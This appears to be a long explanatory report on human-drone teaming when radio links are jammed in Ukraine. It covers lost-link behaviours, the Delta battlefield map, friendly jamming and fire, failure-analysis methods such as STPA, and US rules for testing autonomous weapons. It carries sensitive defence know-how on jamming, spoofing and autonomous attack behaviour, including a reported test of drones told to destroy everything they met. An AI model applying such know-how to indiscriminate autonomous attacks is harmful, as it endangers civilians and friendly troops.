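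## Drones in Ukraine: teaming when the radio link is jammed

In the American trials, pilots could normally reach the drone they were directing. In Ukraine, both armies try to cut that connection, so a Ukrainian drone crew may lose its link on any flight, whereas the Gettysburg's crew lost Link 16 now and then. Operators in one drone unit, Typhoon, told Business Insider that they have to study the enemy's jamming and look for gaps in it before they launch.

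### What the operator and the drone still know

Jamming means transmitting radio signals that stop a receiver from picking out the signal it needs. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares it to playing a second rapper over the first until nobody can follow the words. Jamming can block the operator's commands, the drone's video or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. If only the video fails, the operator can still send commands but cannot see their effect.

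Once contact breaks completely, the operator has the last image, the last reported position and the last order, and keeps receiving news from the rest of the force. The drone has its stored order and what its sensors detect. Neither can correct the other, so their world models diverge. After a minute, a drone flying at 20 metres a second could be anywhere within 1,200 metres of its last reported position. If the operator knows it will fly home along its outward route, they can narrow its position to a stretch of that route.

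Spoofing means sending a false signal that the drone accepts as genuine, such as a fake command or fake navigation data. Fake navigation data can make the drone report a wrong position even when the link works perfectly, and the operator's map then shows the same wrong position. As in the Arizona experiments, this false agreement is harder to notice than a blank screen.

### Counting the drones that jamming stops

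Most of the figures come from the forces doing the jamming. Ukraine's Ground Forces credit electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, with stopping more than half of Russian aerial targets, according to Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*. The 7th Air Assault Corps claimed "up to 95%" in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), published on the annual day honouring electronic warfare troops. The 413th Regiment reported suppressing 696 drones in 19 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. That count leaves out the drones that got through, so it doesn't give a success rate.

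The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a secondary source, estimates that about 30% of Ukrainian drones facing Russian jamming get through. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, that around 10% of strike drones reach well-defended targets. The rest include drones that the Russians shot down. An operator whose screen goes blank may not know whether jamming, gunfire or a fault was responsible, so any count of losses by cause would be rough.

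RUSI also obtained figures from the Ukrainian military on GMLRS, a satellite-guided rocket. Nearly 70% hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only 8% in 2025. No operator controls the rocket in flight, so jamming can harm it only by disrupting its navigation. But Russian air defences also improved over those years, and the figures do not separate their effect from that of jamming.

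Links can fail without jamming. Restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, disrupted Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from 14 to 24 October 2026. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* reports an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that the share of jet-powered drones intercepted fell from 77% to about 74%. The drop may have been small because Ukraine also uses fighters and guns against these drones. The drop itself could also be due to chance.

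### Cables, and drones that finish alone

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending commands and video through a thin cable that unwinds as the drone flies. Russia first used them in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief admitted in January 2026 that his side was still "catching up", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

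According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September, up from about a fifth. The Defence Ministry's deliveries are consistent with a rapid rise. The ministry reports delivering 92% of the previous year's fibre-optic drone total in under four months, more than two and a half times the previous year's pace (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total*).

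The Russian share is less certain. In October 2025, a Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv put it at 20 to 30%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*. In May 2026, a drone operator in the same region told a national telethon that it was 90%, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). The share probably did increase, but each man was describing what he saw in his own sector.

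The other answer is to let software finish the attack. Ukraine aimed for half the drones it bought in 2025 to have some AI guidance, up from less than 1%, according to The Reset, but that goal does not show how many attacks used it. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Use has grown since. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* cites an officer whose unit had used one company's swarm software more than 100 times, with a person choosing the target and the drones deciding which attacked first. Neither army appears to publish how often drones complete an attack without a link, or how often they hit the right target.

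### Return, wait, land or carry on

A drone's program determines what it does when the radio link fails. Laichter and Moroziuk report that some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to where they last had a stable signal. Designers can choose among four basic behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the operator must assume | How a changed situation makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone is on its way back by a known route | The crew has moved, or troops on the route take the drone for an enemy one |
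| Wait | The drone is circling near its last position until the link recovers or power runs low | Another aircraft now needs that airspace, or the drone resumes an outdated order when the link recovers |
| Land | The drone is on the ground near its last position | People have moved underneath it, or the enemy now holds the ground |
| Carry on | The drone will complete its last order and nobody can stop it | The target has left, or someone else has arrived |

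The operator's neighbours need to know the rule too, since they will otherwise see an unexplained drone flying towards them. But a predictable drone also helps the enemy. The officer who spoke to Laichter and Moroziuk said his unit had learned to exploit the way some Russian drones turn back, so that those drones never reached their targets.

### Forty seconds after contact breaks

Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack an enemy truck parked beside a barn. The drone is 1,500 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second, so it needs 75 seconds to reach the truck. It is programmed to continue the attack if the link fails.

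| Time | What happens | What the operator knows | What the drone has stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Jamming cuts the link | Enemy truck at the barn | Attack the vehicle at the barn |
| 25 s | The truck drives away | Enemy truck at the barn | Same order |
| 40 s | A friendly ambulance stops at the barn | Enemy truck at the barn | Same order |
| 50 s | The ambulance's unit reports its position | Friendly ambulance at the barn | Same order |
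| 75 s | The drone arrives and finds one vehicle | Friendly ambulance at the barn | Same order |

The order was right when the operator gave it, and the drone carries it out correctly. From 50 seconds on, the operator knows the order is now wrong but can only warn the ambulance crew. If the warning takes 15 seconds to pass through another headquarters, the crew has 10 seconds to get clear.

A drone programmed to return would be 3 kilometres from the barn by then. One programmed to land would have landed well short of it and might be lost. One programmed to wait would also do no harm at first, but if the link recovered after a minute and the drone automatically resumed its attack, the same accident would happen later. Such a drone should require a new order before it continues.

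An expiry time would also protect the ambulance. If the order expired 30 seconds after the drone lost contact, the drone would stop its attack 900 metres short of the barn. But it would also stop valid attacks, including any on a truck that had not moved.

A more selective rule would compare the drone's remaining flight time to the barn with the ambulance's travel time there. When the link was lost, the drone needed 75 seconds and the ambulance needed 40, so the drone should not have continued. If the drone had needed only 20 seconds, it could have continued. The planner has to subtract the age of the ambulance's position report from its estimated travel time, because a report 15 seconds old would have placed the ambulance 55 seconds away instead of 40. The rule cannot protect a unit that is missing from the shared picture.

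### Delta, Ukraine's shared picture

Ukrainian crews get much of their information about who is where from Delta, a digital map that troops open on phones, tablets and computers. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka created it, and the Defence Ministry took it over in 2023. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* lists drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and reconnaissance units among Delta's sources, and describes eight centres along the front where staff combine the information. Troops now add more than 8 million objects a month, according to the Defence Ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

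*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an underground command post where software put green frames around Russian equipment on screen, blue around Ukrainian forces, and orange where it could not easily tell the two apart. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier, a duty officer logged the coordinates, and a symbol appeared on the map of every nearby unit. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes.

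In *Borrow What Works*, published by the Modern War Institute, James Andreasen, a US Army pilot who worked with Ukrainian forces for six months, describes how people check what the software detects. When it detects a probable vehicle in a video, a person reviews it and labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps just "car" or "unknown". The record keeps the image, time, source and name of whoever reported it, so a drone crew can ask that person whether the vehicle has moved. This guards against the fault in the older data links that turned a "suspect" aircraft into a "hostile" one.

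The check catches false alarms better than omissions. According to the ministry, the detection software finds 70% of the enemy vehicles visible in the video it processes. The other 30% produce no alert for anyone to review, so there may be enemy vehicles in areas where the map shows none.

CSIS reports that Delta never deletes data, which is useful when a target stays put. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a Russian howitzer's record, which listed when troops first saw it, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. Such a record can keep the next crew from wasting a drone on a wreck. A moving target's record loses value much faster, and Andreasen warns that an old coordinate can send a working drone to the wrong place.

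President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained about a similar misreading in September 2025. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements* (2025), he said that Delta marks where Russian soldiers have entered a village but doesn't show that Ukrainian troops may have killed them by evening. Others, including people briefing the US president, then took the village to be occupied. Zelenskyy had political reasons to play down Russian gains, but it is easy to mistake a record of soldiers entering a village for evidence that they still hold it.

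Delta also needs a link. Its servers are abroad, which protects them from Russian strikes, and many frontline troops reach them through the Starlink satellite network. A unit that loses its connection has to work from an ageing copy of the map, if it has one.

### Jamming and shooting at their own drones

A jammer affects every receiver on the frequencies it covers. In Sinéad Baker's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko gives the example of Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drone, which uses the same frequencies as Russia's Zala. Ukrainian troops who jam a Zala therefore also jam any Shark nearby. More than 60 drones may be flying over one mile of front, and Zhluktenko says frightened infantry sometimes jam every frequency they can.

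Soldiers' equipment may not help them tell friendly drones from enemy ones. Simple detectors show that something is transmitting but not whose it is, according to The Ukrainian Week. Fibre-optic drones can't be jammed, but soldiers sometimes disable their own side's because they cut any cable they find. One soldier told Business Insider that everyone in his unit carried scissors for this, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*. In the same article, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. Nobody has published a count of these losses, and Rozhkov's company may gain from replacing lost drones.

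Rozhkov also defends the soldiers. He says it may be better to shoot down something that looks like a drone if it is flying at you from less than 100 metres away. At 20 metres a second, it would reach you within five seconds.

For crews who fly interceptor drones, the risks of attacking and holding back are more evenly balanced. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, says they have very little time to identify a target and sometimes destroy Ukrainian drones, some of which cost up to $300,000. Fear of that mistake makes other crews hold back, and the drone they spare may be a Russian one returning home, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. Telling crews to be more careful would save Ukrainian drones but let more Russian ones escape, while better identification could reduce both errors.

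UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, citing the Moscow Times, reports that Russian commanders often do not tell anti-drone teams about friendly flight paths. Some soldiers then present wreckage from their own side's drones as Ukrainian to collect a reward, which would distort any official count. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, but Ukrainian soldiers describe a very similar failure on their own side.

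Ukrainian forces have tried several remedies:

- Drone crews ask jamming teams to leave certain frequencies alone, as one team told Euromaidan Press (2025).
- Operators message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight.
- A Delta application called Mission Control lets crews schedule flights so that they avoid friendly jamming and one another. CSIS counted about 106,000 planned missions a month.
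- Another application, UA DroneID, labels drones as friend or foe, much as IFF does for aircraft.

All four remedies depend on the information reaching the person with the jammer or the gun. A schedule in Delta does not help an infantryman who hears a drone overhead and has no time to look at a phone. If a friendly drone has to identify itself by radio, jamming may block that signal too. Soldiers still describe losses, so the remedies have not solved the problem, though it might be worse without them.

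### Would more autonomy solve the problem?

Supporters of autonomy point out that an operator cannot supervise a drone without a link. If the drone cannot act alone, the crew loses it and the target escapes. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* calls alternatives such as AI guidance "vital" where jamming destroys communications. A drone that needs no commands in flight could also ignore false commands.

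However, a drone that is protected from jamming in this way also cannot receive messages from its own side. Software might have tracked the vehicle at the barn flawlessly, but the drone could not have received the ambulance's report. Tracking software also makes mistakes that a pilot would correct. Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong feature. He expects this to change as the software improves. Even with better tracking, nobody could tell the drone that an order had been withdrawn.

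Armies accept that they cannot recall an artillery shell, which lands soon after firing at a place the crew chose. A drone that loses its link in the last five seconds is comparable, because a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second can cover only 50 metres in that time. The comparison fails in the barn example, where a vehicle at the same speed could cover 750 metres in the 75 seconds, enough for a different vehicle to take the target's place.

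The comparison fails completely when nobody has chosen a target. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a single test, confirmed by a Ukrainian manufacturer, that took place near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The instructions would have applied equally to a Ukrainian patrol or a civilian in the same area.

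Autonomy in navigation carries much less risk. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a system that navigates by camera when jamming blocks both radio and satellite signals. Its makers built it to keep drones on their missions, but a drone that can determine its position can also fly home, wait in an agreed place or avoid an area where friendly troops are moving.

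## Finding failure modes on paper before a system is built

A drone that loses its radio link can only follow rules chosen beforehand. Engineers can look for mistakes in these rules before building anything by listing the messages a team will exchange and working out how each could fail.

Suppose an air force plans a patrol in which one fighter pilot directs four unarmed drones along a coast. Its concept of operations has five rules:

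1. The pilot gives each drone an area to watch.
2. A ground controller supplies the shared picture by sending tracks and identity labels to the fighter and the drones, and talks to the pilot by radio.
3. When an unknown aircraft appears, planning software on the fighter recommends a drone to inspect it. The pilot approves the recommendation or picks another drone.
4. The drone photographs the aircraft, and its software reports the aircraft's type.
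5. Any link may drop for up to 60 seconds. A drone without a link carries on with its last order.

The rules look sensible, and a busy reviewer might approve them. They contain several serious faults.

### Two loops at different speeds

Military writers often describe a decision as a loop with four stages: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. LaMonica, Drnec and Miller (2022) drew two of these loops side by side, one for the human and one for the machine. Each loop runs at its own pace, and arrows between them show the information that passes from one to the other.

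In the patrol, the planning software takes in the drones' positions, estimates when each could reach the unknown aircraft, selects one and displays the recommendation. The pilot observes the display, compares it with the map, decides and presses a button. That press becomes an input to the software's next loop. If the pilot needs eight seconds per loop and the software needs two, the software completes four loops during one of the pilot's. The pilot may then approve a recommendation that the software has already replaced.

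In a later presentation, *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) argue that a person cannot be "in the loop" for a single decision while AI speeds that decision up. They suggest that people make the higher-level decisions and only supervise the lower-level ones. The patrol follows this advice, since the drones choose their own routes but the pilot decides which drone leaves its area. However, the pilot still makes that decision slowly, while the advice about it changes quickly.

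### Five steps from a drawing to a list of failures

The paired loops show where a team exchanges information, but not what could go wrong there. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, turn them into a method for finding failures. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point on a project's timeline. The method has five steps:

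1. **Draw the activity.** Each participant gets a lane, with their actions in order.
2. **Mark each interaction.** These are the arrows that cross between a human's lane and a machine's. Each arrow ends at the receiver's "observe" stage, so a message that arrives unnoticed counts as a failure.
3. **Apply general failure types,** such as "the output is unstable".
4. **Make them specific,** for example "the recommended drone changes every few seconds".
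5. **Trace causes and effects** backwards and forwards through the drawing.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues suggest six questions about a machine's output. The drones' software for naming aircraft types can illustrate all six:

- **Accuracy:** How likely is an acceptable answer? Software that correctly names 950 of 1,000 aircraft is 95% accurate.
- **Bias:** Do the errors follow a pattern? Suppose 50 of those 1,000 aircraft were friendly tankers, and the software got 40 of them wrong. It is still 95% accurate overall, but only 20% accurate for tankers.
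- **Variability:** Does the same input always give the same answer? A language model may describe one photograph in two different ways.
- **Stability:** Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the answer? A little glare might turn "tanker" into "bomber".
- **Uncertainty:** Does the software allow for unreliable inputs, and does it report how confident it is? A blurred photograph should count for less than a sharp one, and the pilot should be able to see that the answer is a guess.
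- **Robustness:** Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions the designers planned for? Software built for clear weather might do slightly worse in haze, or it might fail completely.

A second set of failure types covers ways people use the output other than as the designer intended. Proper use would be checking the recommended drone's fuel before approving it. In Larwood and colleagues' examples, misuse is following advice without understanding it, and disuse is ignoring advice because earlier advice didn't help.

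They do not define the fourth category, abuse. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who set out the four terms in 1997, used it to mean designers and managers automating a task without considering the effect on the people involved. An example would be a commander giving the pilot eight drones because the software could handle eight.

### The patrol, message by message

The six questions work better for messages from a machine to a person than for messages from a person to a machine. In the published extract of Larwood and colleagues' table, the failure columns are blank for a human-to-machine message. For those messages, analysts can ask whether the instruction is complete, whether it arrives in time and whether the software will interpret it as the sender meant.

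The table gives one failure for each of eight interactions. A full analysis would have several for each.

| Message | From and to | General failure | Specific failure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol area | Pilot to drone | Incomplete instruction | The area has no height limits | The drone climbs to the pilot's altitude |
| Identity label | Ground controller to planning software | Lost uncertainty | The controller thinks a track is probably friendly but can enter only "friend" or "unknown", and picks "friend" | The software never recommends an inspection |
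| Recommended drone | Planning software to pilot | Instability | The recommendation switches between two drones | The pilot approves the wrong one |
| Reasons for the recommendation | Planning software to pilot | Too slow to understand | The pilot needs 20 seconds to read them | The pilot approves without reading, or ignores the software |
| Approval | Pilot to planning software | Late message | The unknown aircraft has changed course | The drone flies to the wrong place |
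| Aircraft type | Drone to pilot | Bias | The software often takes tankers for bombers | The pilot treats a friendly tanker as a threat |
| Remaining fuel | Drone to pilot | Poor robustness | The estimate is wrong in very strong headwinds | The drone cannot get home |
| Link status | Drone to pilot | Inaccuracy | The display shows "connected" for ten seconds after the link drops | The pilot thinks an order got through |

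### Tracing a recommendation that keeps changing

In the third row, an unknown aircraft appears about halfway between Drones 2 and 3. The software calculates that Drone 2 would reach it in 180 seconds and Drone 3 in 182, but each new position report shifts these estimates by a few seconds.

| Time | What happens | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The software recommends Drone 2 | Drone 2 is the best choice |
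| 7 s | New positions arrive and the recommendation switches to Drone 3 | The screen still recommends Drone 2 |
| 8 s | The pilot presses "approve" | Drone 2 will go |
| 9 s | Drone 3 receives the order and leaves, but its link drops before it can confirm | Drone 3 is still watching its area |
| 30 s | The pilot sees that Drone 2 has not moved and sends it by hand | Drone 2 is going, and Drone 3 is still watching its area |
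| 69 s | Drone 3's link recovers | Both drones have left |

Drone 3 flies at 200 metres a second, so it has travelled 12 kilometres by the time its link recovers. Even if it turned round at once, it would need another minute to get back, leaving its area unwatched for about two minutes. An intruder flying at 250 metres a second could cover 30 kilometres in that time. Drone 2 has left its area too, and both drones are heading for the same aircraft.

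Working backwards, the first cause is a stability fault, because a two-second difference is enough to change the recommendation. The second is that the "approve" button applies to whatever is on the screen when the pilot presses it. The lost confirmation then hides the mistake, and the pilot's sensible attempt to correct it empties a second area.

Larwood and colleagues point out that some designs dampen a failure as it spreads while others amplify it. One way to dampen an unstable signal is hysteresis, which requires a clear margin before the output changes. For example, the software could keep recommending Drone 2 unless another drone would arrive at least 15 seconds sooner. However, the recommended drone may sometimes arrive up to 15 seconds later than the best one.

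A margin makes the mix-up rarer but cannot rule it out. Including the drone's number in the approval would be safer, because the software could then reject an approval for Drone 2 after switching to Drone 3. The pilot would have to decide again, but would know that no drone had left.

### An example from an imaginary airport

In Larwood and colleagues' own example, which is also imaginary, an AI tool helps an air traffic controller fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

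They trace the causes and effects of a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. The data might be near the limits of what the tool was designed for, or the landing order might keep changing in response to small changes in the data. The controller might then follow the advice blindly or stop looking at it. One of their proposed remedies is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. That would help to find people who need attention, but an operator who approves 100 recommendations in a row may either not be reading them or be getting good advice.

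The paper reports no trial of the method, so it provides no evidence that analysts who follow the five steps find more failures, or more important ones, than experienced engineers who talk through the same design. It presents the method as a starting point, not as a replacement for established safety analysis.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The best-known alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT helped to develop. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) starts from the idea that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, then work back to the commands that could cause them.

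*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applied STPA to a system much like the patrol. The US Army funded the work. In its general model, one operator supervises several uncrewed aircraft, and software proposes courses of action for the operator to approve or deny.

They first listed the losses, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Next they drew who controls whom, including what each controller believes about the aircraft and the mission. The third step was to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the patrol's "approve" command:

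| How a command can be unsafe | "Approve" in the patrol |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The pilot ignores a good recommendation, and no drone inspects an intruder |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The pilot approves a drone that is short of fuel |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot approves after the unknown aircraft has turned away |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because pressing "approve" is a single act |

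The last step was to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The team found 130 scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. In one scenario, a decision is not urgent when it reaches the operator but becomes urgent later, and nothing alerts the operator to the change. In another, the software revises its plan so often that the operator can never finish checking one. This resembles the failure with Drones 2 and 3, although the team started from a late command rather than an unstable message.

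STPA can also help designers choose between rules. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) used it to compare ways of dividing control between a pilot and automation. The patrol's designers could compare the present rule with one that lets a drone leave its area unless the pilot objects. During a 60-second outage, the present rule could leave an intruder uninspected, while the alternative could leave an area without a drone and the pilot unaware of it.

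### Safe alone, unsafe together

Ordinary STPA examines one command at a time, but teams can fail through a combination of actions that are harmless on their own. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) therefore proposes listing the combinations.

Drones 2 and 3 can each inspect the unknown aircraft or not, and watch their own area or not. These four yes-or-no choices give 16 combinations. It is fine for one drone to inspect while the other watches its area. If both inspect, they leave two areas empty, and if neither does, the unknown aircraft gets through. With all four drones there are 256 combinations, so Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to automate part of the analysis.

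Kopeikin's later doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is better evidence than an imaginary example, but the method's inventor ran the test, and a second analysis of any system may find something new.

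Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, used another extension of STPA, which covers coordination, to analyse a loyal wingman in an air combat mission. The thesis lists 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, and 83 design considerations. Analysts can count a scenario with five causes as one scenario or as five, so the higher total does not mean the thesis is more thorough than the Army study, which lists 130 scenarios.

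The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has compared such an analysis with the experiences of real operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) studies a five-day course for people learning to manage up to three drones. Trainees alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. They sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, particularly when swapping roles. Alerts such as "new detection" occasionally overwhelmed them, and they were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise or how long it would continue a task.

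Stensrud and colleagues conclude that their recommendations directly improved coordination, but they give no before-and-after figures. They analysed only one session in detail, flown under low cloud in February 2024. The study is good evidence that these problems occur in practice, but weak evidence that the analysis fixed them.

### What each method can miss

Larwood and colleagues' method starts from the arrows in a drawing, so analysts may overlook a missing arrow. For example, the patrol's rules include no order to cancel an inspection. When Drone 3's link recovers, the pilot can see that two drones are chasing one aircraft but has no agreed way to call either back. The pilot could assign Drone 3 its old area again, but the drone might finish the inspection before returning. An analyst using STPA is more likely to notice the missing order, because the analyst starts from the unwatched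 area and then asks who could prevent it.

The method also covers only messages between people and machines. If the ground controller says on the radio that Drone 2 "could take that one", the pilot may hear an order or a suggestion, as the Norwegian trainees did. The method would not examine that message, because it passes between two people. On the USS Vincennes, most of the false reports passed from one person to another, so the method would have missed much of what went wrong.

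STPA's weakness is that analysts can stop too early when the fault lies inside an AI system. One of the causes Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues list is simply that the software generates an infeasible plan. An STPA analyst can still ask why, but the six questions make that harder to forget. Asking about bias would lead the analyst to want separate error rates for tankers and bombers, and asking about robustness would lead them to want to know what happens in haze.

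The two methods work well together. Designers could first use STPA to find missing commands and dangerous combinations, then ask the six questions about every message a machine sends to a person. For the patrol, that would mean adding a cancel order, attaching a drone's number to each approval and checking how the recognition software handles tankers.

Both methods depend on an accurate drawing and on analysts who can imagine the failure. The Gettysburg's designers could have correctly drawn an arrow from the ship's IFF system to its crew, but the drawing would have stopped being accurate once the equipment became unreliable. Neither method predicts how often a failure will happen. An analyst can show that a pilot might approve the wrong drone, but only trials with pilots can show whether that happens once in ten approvals or once in 10,000.

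## What US and British rules require to be tested

Armed forces' own rules largely determine whether they have to run trials with real crews. In the United States, the main rules are a directive on autonomous weapons and a manual on testing AI. Both require realistic tests but leave much of the detail to the test planners.

### Which version of Directive 3000.09 applies

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

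In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one and probably still applies.

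It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It excludes any system that is not a weapon, including unarmed vehicles. It would therefore not cover the four unarmed patrol drones in the previous section, even though they could lead the fighter pilot to fire by mistaking a tanker for a bomber.

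Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the weapons in the best-documented shootdowns, are probably exempt from this review, but they would still need testing.

### Realistic tests and understandable displays

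Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated.

The display must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. Near Karbala in 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire by itself. Testing this requirement could have exposed the misunderstanding if the testers had tried that order in automatic mode.

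The weapon must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". The directive doesn't define how far "system" extends, so a display might report every launcher fault but omit a failing IFF interrogator or data link, the information the Gettysburg's crew lacked.

The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. The towed boat that started its engine off California in 2025 shows why any vehicle needs such procedures, but the directive would not have covered that boat unless it was armed.

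### The missing rule on lost communications

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, if communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could not choose and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version has no such sentence. It mentions communications problems and jamming only in its definition of "failure", as possible causes. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Under the definition, this means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission.

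In practice, the change may allow little that the old rule prohibited. A weapon that picks its own targets after losing contact is not semi-autonomous under the new definition either, so it would normally need the senior review. But the new rule no longer states explicitly what a drone must do when testers cut its link.

Even the old rule might not have protected the ambulance in the earlier barn example, because the drone could have treated it as the vehicle the operator had selected. The requirement to finish an attack within the intended time is more useful, because testers can check whether a drone stops when that time runs out.

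### What the test manual measures

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons. It deals mainly with operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate the AI model's interaction with other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the team.

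The manual names several things to evaluate:

- how often the system performs its tasks correctly, and how often it does something unintended
- how quickly it responds, and how much work it can handle
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for
- whether users have confidence in it and can interpret its decisions
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
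- whether their instructions and other resources are good enough

These measures cover much of what went wrong in the cases. For example, it would have been right to test whether the Gettysburg's watch team could recognise a failing IFF system. But the manual sets no pass marks. If a crew catches seven of ten faults in a trial, one tester might accept that result and another might reject it. With only ten faults, the crew's true detection rate could also be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

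In the manual, "workload" means the amount of work the system can handle. The manual covers strain on the operator separately, through measurements of people's mental and physical state. When testers use simulations, it also requires planning for human-systems integration, the Pentagon's term for the wider effort to fit equipment to its users. Extracts from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) require cybersecurity tests to include representative users and a realistic environment. That environment may include the users' procedures and the other systems that exchange data with the one under test.

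The manual also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with examples unlike those used in training. This protects tests from the kind of help the winning tool had in the third DASH sprint, where its makers adjusted the data by hand.

The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover language models that write staff briefs, although it mentions that test plans should allow for hallucinations.

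Instructions and manuals set out what the Pentagon requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Pentagon issued two guidebooks in 2025 on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September.

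### Retesting after an update

The directive requires enough further testing after any change to a weapon that has had its first operational test to show that critical safety features still work. Testers should use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. The directive also requires more testing, at the direction of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, when an update creates or alters an "operating state". A change to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

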